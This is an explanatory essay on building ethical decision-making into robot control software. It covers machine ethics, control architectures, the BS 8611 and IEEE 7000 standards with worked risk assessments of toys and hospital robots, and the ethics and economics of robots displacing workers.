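# Building ethical decision-making into robot control: practical guidelines and formal machine ethics

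## What does it mean to build ethical decisions into a robot's control software?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* defines a robot as a physical machine that senses its surroundings and moves. A robot's software takes input from cameras, microphones and distance sensors, and drives actuators, the parts that push on the world, such as a wheel or a gripper. Driverless cars count as robots under this definition, and human-shaped machines make up only a tiny share of the total. The typical factory robot follows a complete script with hardly any sensing, so ethical questions about it are really about the people who wrote the script and installed the machine. But when a robot chooses its own actions around people, some choices will be worse for them than others, and somebody has to make sure it avoids the worse ones.

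The ethical decisions a robot faces can be small. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Misselhorn (2022) starts with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird on the carpet and can suck it up, steer round it or chase it away. Ordinary vacuum robots cannot make that choice, though researchers have tried fitting a prototype with a module that takes animals' lives into account. A care robot faces harder decisions, such as how often to remind someone to take her medicine and how long to wait before alerting the family that she has not moved.

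### Two questions that people confuse

"Ethical robot" can mean a robot that people design and use responsibly, or a robot whose own software applies ethical rules. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues divide the field the same way. The larger branch studies how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave so that robots do less harm. The smaller branch, machine ethics, studies and builds machines whose own software takes ethical considerations into account when choosing actions.

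A hospital delivery robot raises two kinds of ethical question. The first is whether it should replace the hospital's porters, which people must decide before the robot runs, so no rule in its software can settle it. The second is how the robot should act while it is running, such as whether to squeeze past a patient walking slowly with a frame or wait behind her. The software must decide this on the spot because no manager is there to do so. Practical guidelines such as BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, mostly deal with the first kind of question, while machine ethics deals with the second. The two overlap somewhat, because people must choose the robot's rules, test them and answer for them, which is design work. The UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a British white paper, divides the human side into the perspectives of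 designers and operators, and lists job loss, bias, deception, privacy and safety among their concerns.

People who assess a robot's design distinguish hazards from risks. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, and an *ethical hazard* includes psychological, social and environmental harm as well as physical injury. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. An open staircase is a hazard for a wheeled robot and for anyone standing below it. A locked gate reduces the risk to nearly nothing, although the hazard is still there.

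Rules for the robot's own choices set out obligations, prohibitions and permissions. An *obligation* is something the robot must do, a *prohibition* is something it must not do, and a *permission* is anything it is not prohibited from doing. Prohibiting an act is the same as obliging the robot not to do it. Deontic logic, the logic of such rules, expresses this relation in formulas.

### How a robot gets from sensing to movement

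Until the mid-1980s, most researchers controlled mobile robots with a single pipeline. The robot built a model of the world from sensor data, a planner used that model to work out the steps towards a goal, and an execution program ran them. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. When a step failed, the robot carried on with the next one, and researchers had to run after it and hit the emergency stop.

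In 1986, Rodney Brooks proposed an alternative that did away with plans and linked sensors to motors through networks of small, fast programs. Those robots moved quickly without hitting things. But the approach peaked with Herbert, a robot built to collect soda cans, and Gat knew of no record of Herbert ever completing the whole job without a fault. A robot with no memory also has trouble when its sonar briefly fails to detect a wall.

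By the early 1990s, at least three research groups had independently settled on a three-layer compromise. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) map most robot controllers onto such a scheme, using the example of a robot delivering a package to room 221. The top layer holds that goal. The middle layer breaks it into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom layer turns each task into motor commands, such as raising the arm to the doorknob and turning the wrist.

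The layers differ mostly in how they deal with time. The bottom layer, which Gat calls the controller, runs a loop from sensors to motors. Each cycle has to finish within a short fixed time, and the layer keeps almost no record of the past. The sequencer in the middle stores what has happened and uses it to pick the next behaviour. The deliberator at the top predicts and plans, and the robot may change behaviour several times before this layer produces a result.

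The scheme fits many real machines only loosely. Gat assigns moving through a doorway to the controller, while Vanderelst and Winfield put opening the door among the tasks. *HARMONIC* (2024) has two layers, a strategic one for planning and a tactical one for control, with collision avoidance in a separate controller. Still, most modern robots combine slow reasoning with fast control in a similar way, according to *SkiROS2* (2023), a paper on a robot control platform.

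If a child steps out in front of the robot, the deliberator's ethical verdict will come too late, so whatever protects the child has to sit in the fast loop. But the fast loop cannot work out that the package for room 221 contains another patient's medicine. Vanderelst and Winfield would let software check conduct at any level, from the delivery to the opening of the door to the movement of the arm. To judge the delivery, though, the software first has to break it down into movements, because a single movement, such as opening a door, can injure someone standing behind it.

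### Where an ethical decision can enter

Developers can settle some ethical questions in the robot's design, for example by fitting motors too weak to injure anyone or omitting the camera from a robot that works in bedrooms. They can also write a fixed limit into the control software. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues had their robot stop half a metre from a dangerous object or from a second robot that stood in for a human. A limit like this is fast and easy to test, but it applies even when there is a good reason to come closer.

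A separate checking module, or ethical layer, can inspect the actions that the rest of the software proposes before they reach the motors. The ethics can also be part of a learned policy, which is a mapping from what the robot senses to what it does, learned from examples or rewards. Any ethical content in the policy comes from the choice of those examples and rewards, and nobody can point to the line of code that protects the patient on the walking frame.

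In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor sorts machines by how ethics enters their behaviour. Almost anything can be an *ethical impact agent*, even a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and hands over the right sum, or an aircraft alarm that sounds when the ground is near. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies the ethical information in a situation, applies general principles to it and can work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something), with ordinary human adults as the model. Moor considered explicit agents the right target because full agency was too ambitious a goal and implicit agency too modest.

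Weak motors and half-metre limits make a robot an implicit ethical agent. A checking module that compares options against stated principles arguably makes it an explicit one. A learned policy is hard to classify. Moor allowed that a neural network might acquire ethical insight through training, but a network that avoids hurting people only because training penalised it looks a lot like an implicit agent such as a cash machine. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

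The people who build these robots also have trouble separating implicit from explicit ethical agents. In 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. In one, by Briggs and Scheutz, the robot declines an instruction if its software determines that obeying would damage the robot. Although the software reasons about obligation and permissibility, Winfield and colleagues call the robot more properly implicit because it avoids bad outcomes only for itself. Later in the same article they describe all five as certainly implicit and arguably explicit. A developer may do better to ask whether the software compares the ethical consideration with other things as it runs, or whether the developers settled that comparison beforehand.

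Ethical control software goes beyond safety engineering when it has to weigh safety against another value, which a rule about stopping distance does not do. Misselhorn gives the example of care for old people, where avoiding health risks at all costs can conflict with a person's autonomy. Winfield and colleagues appeal to intention instead. They describe a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. The act keeps the child safe and is also moral because of the intention behind it, and they argue that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. Misselhorn's answer is better, because a fence round the hole also embodies good intentions, so intention does not separate an ethical robot from an ordinary safety measure.

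Building ethical decisions into a robot's software may not give the robot ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that weak notions of machine ethics may fall short of what we would normally call having an ethics, while strong ones may describe machines that do not yet exist.

### Where the rules come from and what they compute

*Artificial morality* (2005) distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways of giving a robot the principles it applies while it runs, and these names are still used. In a top-down approach, people state the principles and programmers turn them into rules. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from data. Hybrid approaches start from values that people have set and use learning to adapt them to particular settings. Winfield and colleagues use "top-down" and "bottom-up" the other way round, so readers comparing papers should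 check which meaning each one uses.

The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes the assumptions behind top-down and bottom-up design. Top-down designers assume that people already know enough about the subject and only have to implement that knowledge. Bottom-up designers assume that the machine can learn how to act from enough correctly labelled examples.

Misselhorn sees problems both with programming moral rules into a robot and with having it learn morality from the bottom up. Someone who writes the rule "do the least harm" must decide how far into the future, and how far from the robot, to count harm. Reasoning about duties may need forms of logic in which no procedure always reaches an answer. Rules also face the frame problem, because any new fact might matter and nobody can list in advance which ones will. She does not think this rules out the approach, because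 a robot needs only part of morality in the form of rules. She is more critical of bottom-up learning, because it is difficult to tell when a machine has learnt enough, what it will do next or how it reached a decision. She would confine such systems to strictly controlled laboratories, and putting a language model in charge of a robot's plans conflicts with that advice.

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues for rules on the grounds that people can predict the robot's behaviour and scrutinise its decisions. Bremner and colleagues chose rules for much the same reasons. They wanted to verify the software mathematically and let people read its reasoning. Neither advantage makes the rules right, because a robot can follow a bad rule predictably and transparently.

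Designers must separately choose the content of the rules. A consequentialist robot would predict the outcome of each available action and take the one whose outcome scores best. A duty-based robot would check each action against its obligations and prohibitions and reject any that broke one, however good the outcome. The consequentialist robot must therefore forecast what people nearby will do, while the duty-based robot must classify its own actions correctly, for example by recognizing that pointing a camera at a patient's chart breaches privacy.

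### Why Asimov's laws are not yet a program

Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story, are top-down rules, but they are not ready to build into a robot. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or Second. The laws are easy to understand, but this is misleading because readers fill in the meaning of "harm" without noticing. Moor points out that the First Law, applied literally, might oblige a robot to roam the world preventing harm, or a robot assistant to interfere with its owner's plans because they carry some risk. The ranking of the laws also doesn't help when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

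Vanderelst and Winfield want a set of rules to be complete and decidable, so that the software can compute a definite verdict on any outcome it predicts. They are fairly optimistic that this can be done for a particular machine, since a robot has limited senses, movements and tasks. It should be easier, for example, to define a good driver than a good person.

Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws as a familiar test case, without endorsing them, and their program shows how much programmers must add to the laws even for a small arena. A second robot stands in for the human being. The software assumes that this stand-in walks in a straight line towards some object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops if it comes within half a metre of the first robot. It treats harm as a matter of distance, so the closer the stand-in gets to a dangerous object, the worse the outcome. To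 cover harm "through inaction", the software uses a threshold. If every task under consideration would leave the stand-in too close to danger, the software generates three more, each a point on the stand-in's path where the first robot could intercept it. The team wrote the ranking of the laws as a series of if-then-else statements, and also needed lower-ranking rules about which interception is most likely to work. These rules favour a shorter walk when the danger is close, because walking carries some risk of falling, but favour arriving early and waiting when the danger is far off.

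None of this is in Asimov's wording, and another team could have made other choices. Distance is a fair measure of harm when the danger is a hole in the floor, but it cannot measure the harm of an insult, a breach of privacy or a lost job. The experimenters also labelled the dangerous objects beforehand, so the robot did not identify them itself.

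## What do the practical guidelines ask developers to do?

In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, published five principles of robotics. Unlike Asimov's laws, they address people rather than robots. Designers should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, so they should design and operate robots to comply with the law as far as practicable, including privacy law. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security. No one should design a robot to deceive vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that it is a machine. People should also be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

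Under these principles, a hospital whose delivery robot knocks over a patient cannot blame the robot. But the principles do not specify how the hospital, the manufacturer and the programmers should share the blame, and they are too general to show a developer what to check before the robot goes onto the ward. BS 8611 gives developers a procedure for that. Winfield says in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019) that BS 8611 incorporates the EPSRC principles and is almost certainly the world's first explicit ethical standard in robotics.

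### What kind of document BS 8611 is

BSI, the British national standards body, has published two editions of BS 8611. It published the first, *BS 8611:2016* (2016), in April 2016 and withdrew it in March 2023. That edition offers only guidance and recommendations, and nobody can claim to comply with it, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause review on the trade site MachineBuilding.net.

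The second edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), revises the list of hazards in Table 1, the ethical guidelines in Clause 5, and the material on verification and validation in Clause 7. BSI said it made the changes because new types of robot had appeared since 2016 and brought new ethical hazards.

BS 8611 concentrates on *ethical harm* because other standards already cover the physical safety of industrial, medical and personal care robots. It defines ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well ...", and its examples include stress, embarrassment, deception and humiliation. Physical dangers are still relevant because most of them also cause fear. Under this definition, a self-driving vehicle that just misses a pedestrian may well have done harm even though it injured nobody.

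### The four steps of an assessment

Developers who follow BS 8611 identify their robot's ethical hazards, judge the risk from each one, choose ways to reduce it and check that those measures work. The standard includes a table of example hazards to help with the first step, and the 2016 edition sorts the hazards into four groups.

| Group | Hazards in the 2016 edition |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust; intentional or unintentional deception; anthropomorphisation (treating the robot as if it were human); loss of privacy and confidentiality; lack of respect for cultural diversity and pluralism; robot addiction; loss of employment |
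| Application | Misuse; unsuitable divergent use; dehumanisation of people in their relationship with robots; inappropriate "trust" of a human by a robot; a self-learning system exceeding its remit |
| Commercial and financial | Appropriation of legal responsibility and authority; employment issues; equality of access; learning by robots with some autonomy; informed consent |
| Environmental | Environmental awareness in the robots themselves; environmental awareness in their operation and application |

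Winfield counts 20 hazards, which matches the list here if intentional and unintentional deception count as two. The list is a starting point. Developers should also review the hazards with the people, and even the animals, that the robot may affect. They should consider unauthorised use, foreseeable misuse and the psychological effect of a failure in the control system.

Each hazard has its own row in the table. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* gives one of them in full:

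| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ethical hazard | Inappropriate "trust" of a human by a robot |
| Ethical risk | Malign or inadequate human control |
| Mitigation | A model of appropriate human control |
| Comment | The robot should reach a safe state that takes account of its other tasks |
| Verification/validation | Software verification; expert guidance |

In a hospital, the hazard might be a visitor who tells the delivery robot to open its medicine drawer. The developers would give the software a model of who may give the robot which orders. They would also make sure that the robot does not block a fire door by stopping there after it refuses an order. They would then verify the software and ask experts whether the model is right.

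The second step is to judge the risk in words, numbers or both. A robot should generally pose no more ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing. This comparison works reasonably well for hospital deliveries, because porters also see patients half-dressed and overhear diagnoses. Developers can ask whether a robot with a camera intrudes more on patients' privacy, which it probably does if it stores the pictures. The comparison works badly for hazards that exist only because the robot is a machine. A child who believes that her babysitter likes her may well be right, so the babysitter is not a useful baseline for a toy that says it likes her.

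Even if a robot passes the comparison with a human, its designers should also make each ethical risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety practice, this means reducing a risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth. If the delivery robot can find its way just as well with a laser scanner, its designers should remove the camera, even if it is no more intrusive than a porter. The test is harder to apply when the harm is humiliation, because developers have no agreed way to weigh humiliation against the price of a scanner.

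The third step is to reduce the risks, for which BS 8611 gives an order of preference. Designers should first try to remove the hazard through "inherently ethical design", such as leaving out the camera. Where that is not feasible, they should protect users with safeguards, such as a shutter that closes in bedrooms. Manuals and warning signs can also help. However, some people around a robot cannot read a manual or understand an alarm, and developers must make sure that this inability does not create further risks.

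In the last step, *verification* checks that the robot does what its specification requires, and *validation* checks that it does what its users expect. The 2016 edition suggests six methods: checking the robot with its users, verifying its software, consulting experts, studying its economic and social effects, having lawyers assess it, and running compliance tests. The guide acknowledges that verification needs a precise ethical specification, which may be hard to obtain. Engineers can test whether a robot deletes its pictures within a minute, for example, but to test whether it respects a patient's dignity they first need a written account of what that involves. The guide also acknowledges that validation results may differ between users.

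### A teddy bear on paper

The best-known worked example is a toy that does not exist. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, imagine a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a wireless connection and an online chatbot. It recognises its owner's face, tells stories, sings and crawls across the floor. It also has a child-minder mode, in which parents can watch, listen and speak through the bear from somewhere else. The assessment covers thirteen hazards, including these:

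| Hazard | Risk | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | Medium | Give it an audible crawling sound |
| Battery overheating | A faulty battery or charger overheats or catches fire | Medium | Use consumer rechargeable batteries, not lithium-ion ones |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a function that makes the bear "need to sleep" |
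| Deception | The child believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Announce child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices in it |
| Over-trust by the parents | They come to rely on child-minder mode | High | Remove child-minder mode |
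| Uncanny valley (unease at something almost lifelike) | The child becomes afraid of the bear | Low | Use a cartoon voice; try the bear out with children early |
| Weak security | Hackers take over the bear's sensors and controls | High | Encrypt its communications and protect passwords properly |

The most drastic result is the removal of child-minder mode. This function could easily have passed a conventional safety assessment, because it injures nobody. Winfield and Winkle thought the danger of parents leaving a child with a toy as the minder was too serious for a warning label to be enough.

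The table's letters for high, medium and low are supposed to show how likely a risk is, so a battery fire gets the same "medium" as a stumble over a teddy bear, although a fire could be far worse. A developer with a limited budget would need a separate severity rating to decide which problem to fix first. The table also has no second rating for the risk that remains after each mitigation, and no column for verification or validation, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the risks is as low as reasonably practicable.

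Some of the mitigations work against each other. A bear that says it needs to sleep will seem more alive to a small child, which the rule about the chatbot's language is meant to prevent. The bear also needs a data logger so that investigators can find out what happened in an accident, but a record of what the bear did with a child is private. Winfield and Winkle propose storing only the last few hours of data and keeping it inside the bear. BS 8611 has little advice on such conflicts, so developers have to work out compromises themselves.

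### Toys and hospital robots

In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then assessed Purrble, a small, commercially available plush animal that helps children calm down. It vibrates like a racing heart, slows down as the child strokes it and eventually purrs. Its program is little more than a counter that adds a point when somebody touches the toy's back and subtracts 20 when somebody turns it upside down. The team found no privacy or security risks because Purrble has no network connection and stores no data.

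Most of the hazards the team found were psychological. A child might become so dependent on Purrble, a calming toy, that a flat battery makes her more anxious. The team rated this risk medium and suggested a battery indicator and limits on playing time. Other children might come to see the toy as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. There were also physical hazards. The fur was not washable, although children in a classroom might share the toy, and the battery pack was hard enough to hurt someone if an upset child threw it.

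The risk levels in the Purrble table are less convincing than the hazards it lists. The risk that the toy disturbs family relationships is rated "L/M/H", which covers every possible level. The team rated over-reliance on the toy low to medium, partly because it was new to the market and few people owned one. This mixes total harm across the market with harm to one child. Having few owners limits the total, but it doesn't help a child who relies on Purrble in place of proper help.

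Eleven university researchers carried out this assessment, including two who had written the earlier research papers on Purrble's design. They had experience in psychology, ethics, social robotics and AI, and they say a team would not easily find the indirect risks, such as bullying, from BS 8611 alone. A small toy company may have nobody with that background. The study ends with recommendations, so it does not show whether the manufacturer made the fur washable or whether any child became dependent on the toy.

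McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, applied the method to a robot that was about to enter service in the radiology department of a European hospital. They began with the ethics canvas, a worksheet for recording whom a technology will affect and how. They identified 49 likely effects on the people concerned and 11 ways in which failure or misuse could affect the service, and developed eight mitigations in response. They then assessed the ethical risks under BS 8611, identified nine high-likelihood risks and developed eight further mitigations.

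The second eight are good evidence that the BS 8611 method adds something to open-ended brainstorming, but weaker evidence that it adds more than another round of brainstorming would have, because the team did not try that. McGinn and colleagues, who include Winfield, describe the risk assessment as the more objective of the two tools, yet Winfield calls the same method subjective in both toy studies. Winfield promotes the method and is an author of all three studies, which is another reason to want tests by other people.

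*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system for nursing care* (2022) describes how a team of nurses, physicians, engineers and healthcare researchers in a German project used BS 8611 while developing a robot arm to help nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. The team held three focus groups with 16 nurses and interviewed four patients and four relatives. They included the resulting ethical risks in the engineers' safety risk analysis and chose a way to check each requirement, such as a software test for a sensor or a legal assessment for the use of personal data.

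The nurses worried most about safety and about the robot making more work for them. One pointed out that a colleague helping to turn a patient would notice a wound on the far side, but the robot would not. Six of the eight patients and relatives brought up staffing levels, which the nurses rarely put among their top concerns. Nobody in either group mentioned that the robot might fail to detect the leg of a patient with dark skin, or that it might harm the environment. The team added the first risk from the literature and the second from its own discussions. The team found BS 8611 useful because it helped them address risks as well as list them, but they had to work out for themselves how to involve users. None of the participants had experience with the robot, which was still at an early stage, so their answers were predictions.

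### How much depends on the assessors

The German team's experience suggests that an assessment's results depend heavily on who takes part. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, object that BS 8611 lists ethical hazards without describing how to find them. They adapted a method from safety engineering in which teams ask what would happen if each of a machine's functions happened late, did too much or had the opposite effect. In their version, participants compare the robot's behaviour with what its user expects. For a robot that reminds someone to take her medicine, they might ask, "What if the reminder came later than she expects?"

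The researchers tried this with five university colleagues and then with 13 secondary-school students aged 13 to 17. Both groups considered a robot that gives medicine reminders, offers a video call to a user who seems lonely and suggests stretching exercises to one who has not moved for a while. They identified three hazards missing from the 2023 edition of BS 8611. A user might begin to doubt her own feelings because the robot keeps suggesting that she is lonely. She might connect seeing people with being unhappy, since the robot offers company as a cure. Or she might lose touch with a culture that values stillness, because the robot treats sitting still as a problem.

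Of the students who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. These hazards were dehumanisation, lack of privacy and cultural flattening, the researchers' name for the gradual loss of one's own culture. The first two are already in BS 8611, so a careful reader of its table would have found them. The workshops were small and short of time, and Menon and colleagues present them only as a proof of concept. Still, three additions from two workshops suggest that the standard's list is some way from complete.

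Two teams that identify the same hazards could still assign them different risk levels. Winfield and Winkle accept that the process is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust. Cultural differences make this harder, since the same toy may put one child at more psychological risk than another. Winfield and Winkle recommend that designers involve potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds and get help from psychologists or social scientists, rather than rely on their own judgement. Designers should also repeat the assessment throughout the product's life.

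This is good advice for finding hazards, as the nursing project shows, but it may not make the risk levels more consistent. A wider group can disagree more, and the German nurses and patients had different priorities. For many hazards the disagreement matters little, because good password protection and a replaceable battery are worth having whether the risk is medium or high. It matters a great deal for RoboTed's child-minder mode, because a team that rated the parents' over-trust as a medium risk might have kept the function and added a warning. When a rating decides whether a function stays in the product, it would make sense for two groups to rate the risk separately and explain any difference.

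### Starting from values instead of harms

The German researchers were also concerned that BS 8611 focuses on what a robot should avoid and contains little about what it should be good for. IEEE 7000-2021 covers both. It comes from the IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, which launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in April 2016. In 2019 Winfield listed the standard among 14 in preparation, under the title "Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns During System Design".

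A team that follows IEEE 7000 first describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. It then works with those people to identify the values at stake, considering the system's likely benefits and harms, its effect on people's character, and the duties people owe one another. The team ranks these values and turns them into *ethical value requirements*, which engineers translate into system requirements they can build and test. They use the risk to each value to guide the design, and they keep stakeholders informed about how their concerns are being addressed.

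For the hospital delivery robot, patients might say that they value privacy. The team could turn this into a requirement that nobody can use the robot to look at patients. The engineers could then write a rule that the robot overwrites each camera image within a few seconds, and a test for that rule. The records link the test to the rule and the rule to the patients' concern, so a programmer who later wants to keep the images for a month to improve navigation can see why the rule exists and whom to ask before changing it. The same team might well have arrived at the same rule with BS 8611 alone, but the standard's table would not record these links.

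This traceability shows where a requirement came from, but not whether it is right. If the hospital's managers ranked speed above privacy, the team could trace that choice just as accurately. The process also depends on who takes part, for the same reasons an ethical risk assessment does. A patient with dementia may have the most to lose from a robot in the corridor and be the least likely to attend a workshop about it.

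### Do companies use these documents?

BS 8611 and IEEE 7000 are voluntary, but Winfield described four ways such standards could still come into general use. Licensing authorities can require compliance, especially with safety standards. Companies can advertise their compliance to customers who care about ethics. Engineers whose professional bodies have codes of conduct can press their employers to comply. And governments can make compliance a condition of their contracts, which affects every supplier down the chain.

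Three of these routes depend on compliance, but the 2016 edition of BS 8611 ruled out any claim of compliance with it, so a hospital could not require its suppliers to comply. The hospital could ask to see a supplier's ethical risk assessment, but it would have to judge the assessment's quality itself.

Formal assessment appears to be far from routine. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, write that developers typically identify ethical hazards in an ad hoc way, "if at all", and have no legal duty to show that they have dealt with them adequately. This is the judgement of researchers proposing their own method, and they did not survey companies. But it fits the case of Purrble. When Winfield, van Maris and colleagues asked its maker, Sproutel, about ordinary toy hazards such as choking, the company could point to certificates of compliance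 with product safety requirements. The researchers believed that their assessment of the ethical risks was the first for any commercial smart robot toy.

Cost may be part of the explanation. A toy company that adopted every mitigation in these assessments would have to pay for washable fur, replaceable parts and sustainable materials, and might have to drop a function that parents want. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues leave open whether such a company could still make an adequate return, and they see value in a quality mark that would help buyers recognise a responsibly designed toy. Ignoring ethical hazards can also be expensive. Germany banned the doll My Friend Cayla for privacy reasons, and BS 8611's table lists loss of privacy as a hazard.

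## What do the guidelines say about robots displacing workers?

*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* lists loss of employment among its societal hazards and employment issues among its commercial and financial ones. Displaced workers can lose a whole job, some of its tasks or the skill needed to do it. Of the standard's six kinds of check, the economic and social assessment suits job loss best, because no software test can show what happened to displaced workers such as hospital porters.

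BS 8611 compares a robot with a human doing the same thing, which works badly for displacement. A human porter who pushes a trolley puts no porter out of work, so any robot that replaces a porter fails the comparison. Taken literally, the comparison would rule out a great many commercial robots, which the standard's writers presumably did not intend. The standard also has no method for weighing better service against the jobs of the people who provide it now.

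Even people who promote ethical risk assessment can overlook job losses. Winfield and Winkle mention loss of employment when they introduce BS 8611, but none of the 13 hazards they assess for their imaginary robot teddy bear concerns jobs, although its child-minder mode does a babysitter's work. They removed that mode to protect the child, and any benefit to babysitters was unintended.

BSI intends the 2023 edition for managers, operators and systems integrators as well as designers. This matters for displacement because a manager usually decides whether the porters keep their jobs.

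The IEEE's documents are more general. The aims of its code of ethics include public welfare, and Winfield describes human well-being as the central tenet of its ethics initiative. *Ethically Aligned Design*, the initiative's main discussion document, covers economics. But none of the 14 standards that IEEE groups were drafting in 2019 mentions job loss in its title. The two closest standards are about how employers handle data and measures of well-being.

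Other documents are more specific. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, would require developers who automate human labour to assess job losses and redeployment, publish their plans and make sure that the public finds the result acceptable. Shift (2025), an organisation that advises companies on human rights, suggests questions for business leaders about whether they talk to workers whose jobs may be affected, whether they have considered retraining, and whether they have thought about workers at their customers' companies. The last question is the most relevant to robot manufacturers, because their products mostly replace other companies' employees.

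The Association of German Engineers gave similar advice for an earlier generation of industrial robots. Its recommendations for socially acceptable automation, described in *Service robots in the mirror of reflective research*, included early and continuous cooperation on each project.

### Should an engineer build a robot that takes jobs?

These documents assume that someone will build the robot. Marshall (2023), in *A Roboticist's Guide to the Engineering Ethics of Job Automation*, asks whether an engineer should take on the work at all. He separates developing new job-replacing technology from applying existing technology, and judges both by three ethical theories.

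Marshall draws on Aristotle's virtue ethics, which concerns what a person of good character would do. The relevant virtues are courage, truthfulness and aspiration, and each lies between an excess and a deficiency. A truthful roboticist cannot look only at the good that automation does. She should want to succeed, but not regardless of the harm to other people, and she needs the prudence to foresee the consequences of her choices. Marshall takes it as established that robots reduce workers' opportunities, so he concludes that she will avoid job-replacing technology except in extraordinary circumstances. She can also campaign for policies that protect workers.

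In Kant's version of duty ethics, a person tests a plan by imagining it as a rule for everyone. Marshall tries the rule "I will work to create technology that eliminates jobs." If everyone followed it, all jobs would eventually disappear, including the roboticist's own, so the rule would defeat itself. But she could describe the same work as creating technology that makes its owners richer, and that rule passes the test.

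Marshall acknowledges the problem and turns to another of Kant's formulations, which requires that the rule could serve as a law of nature. He argues that a species naturally acts to expand, so no law of nature could impoverish most of its members. In a country without a basic income or something similar, a roboticist would therefore have a duty not to develop new technology that replaces jobs. She could still apply existing technology, because today's machines cannot eliminate every job.

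This distinction is hard to defend, because a porter who loses his job to an old kind of robot is as badly off as one who loses it to a new kind. If the practice is wrong because it impoverishes people, existing robots can do that too. Marshall's first test also counts against work that nobody objects to, such as a doctor's effort to end a disease, which would put her out of a job if it succeeded.

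Utilitarians judge an action by the happiness and unhappiness it is likely to cause. Marshall, following John Stuart Mill, counts the amount of happiness, its quality and its probability. For a delivery robot, a utilitarian would weigh the benefit to patients who get their medicine sooner against the harm to porters who lose their wages and perhaps their sense of purpose, taking into account the chance that those porters soon find other work. The answer could differ from town to town, since a layoff does more harm where jobs are scarce.

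The theories also differ on whether it matters that refusing the work may achieve little. Marshall cites Loi, who believes that job-replacing robots make workers worse off overall but denies that individual roboticists must refuse to build them, because refusing would probably make little difference. Marshall suspects that this view contradicts major ethical theories. It does seem to contradict Marshall's arguments from virtue and duty, which do not depend on whether a colleague would build the robot instead. For a utilitarian, though, Loi's point is serious.

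The duty argument depends on basic income, which engineers cannot provide through robot design. *The Impact of Robotics and Automation on Working Conditions and Employment* (Pham, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018), an opinion piece from an IEEE ethics committee, discusses basic income alongside better education and a tax on companies whose robots displace workers. In 2017 the European Parliament rejected a motion to examine such a tax. The economist Larry Summers objected that robots do not differ fundamentally from other technologies that may eliminate jobs, such as software, which nobody taxes for that reason. Pham and colleagues suspect that the deciding factor may be who owns the robots.

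### What robots have done to employment

The utilitarian calculation depends on how robots affect jobs. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published the best-known estimate of this effect in 2020. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* describes their data, which combined robot counts for 19 industries with US figures on population, employment and wages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worked out how exposed each local labour market was to robots from its mix of industries. An area with many car plants counted as highly exposed, because carmakers in general were buying robots. This method is better than comparing companies that bought robots with those that did not, because a company may buy robots when it is already growing.

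Between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. The fall in employment amounts to roughly 3.3 jobs lost per robot. The losses were greatest in the areas that used the robots, since people elsewhere got cheaper goods without the layoffs. Routine manual work, such as assembly, was mainly affected. According to Robohub, Acemoglu said the result didn't support the view that robots will take every job, but did show that automation is "a real force to be grappled with".

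Other studies have reached different results. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* reports that Graetz and Michaels studied 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found no evidence that robots affected total employment. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, and prices fell. But some workers can lose out even when total employment is steady. Pham and colleagues note that, in an earlier version of the same study, low- and middle-skilled workers lost pay, though nobody's working hours fell significantly.

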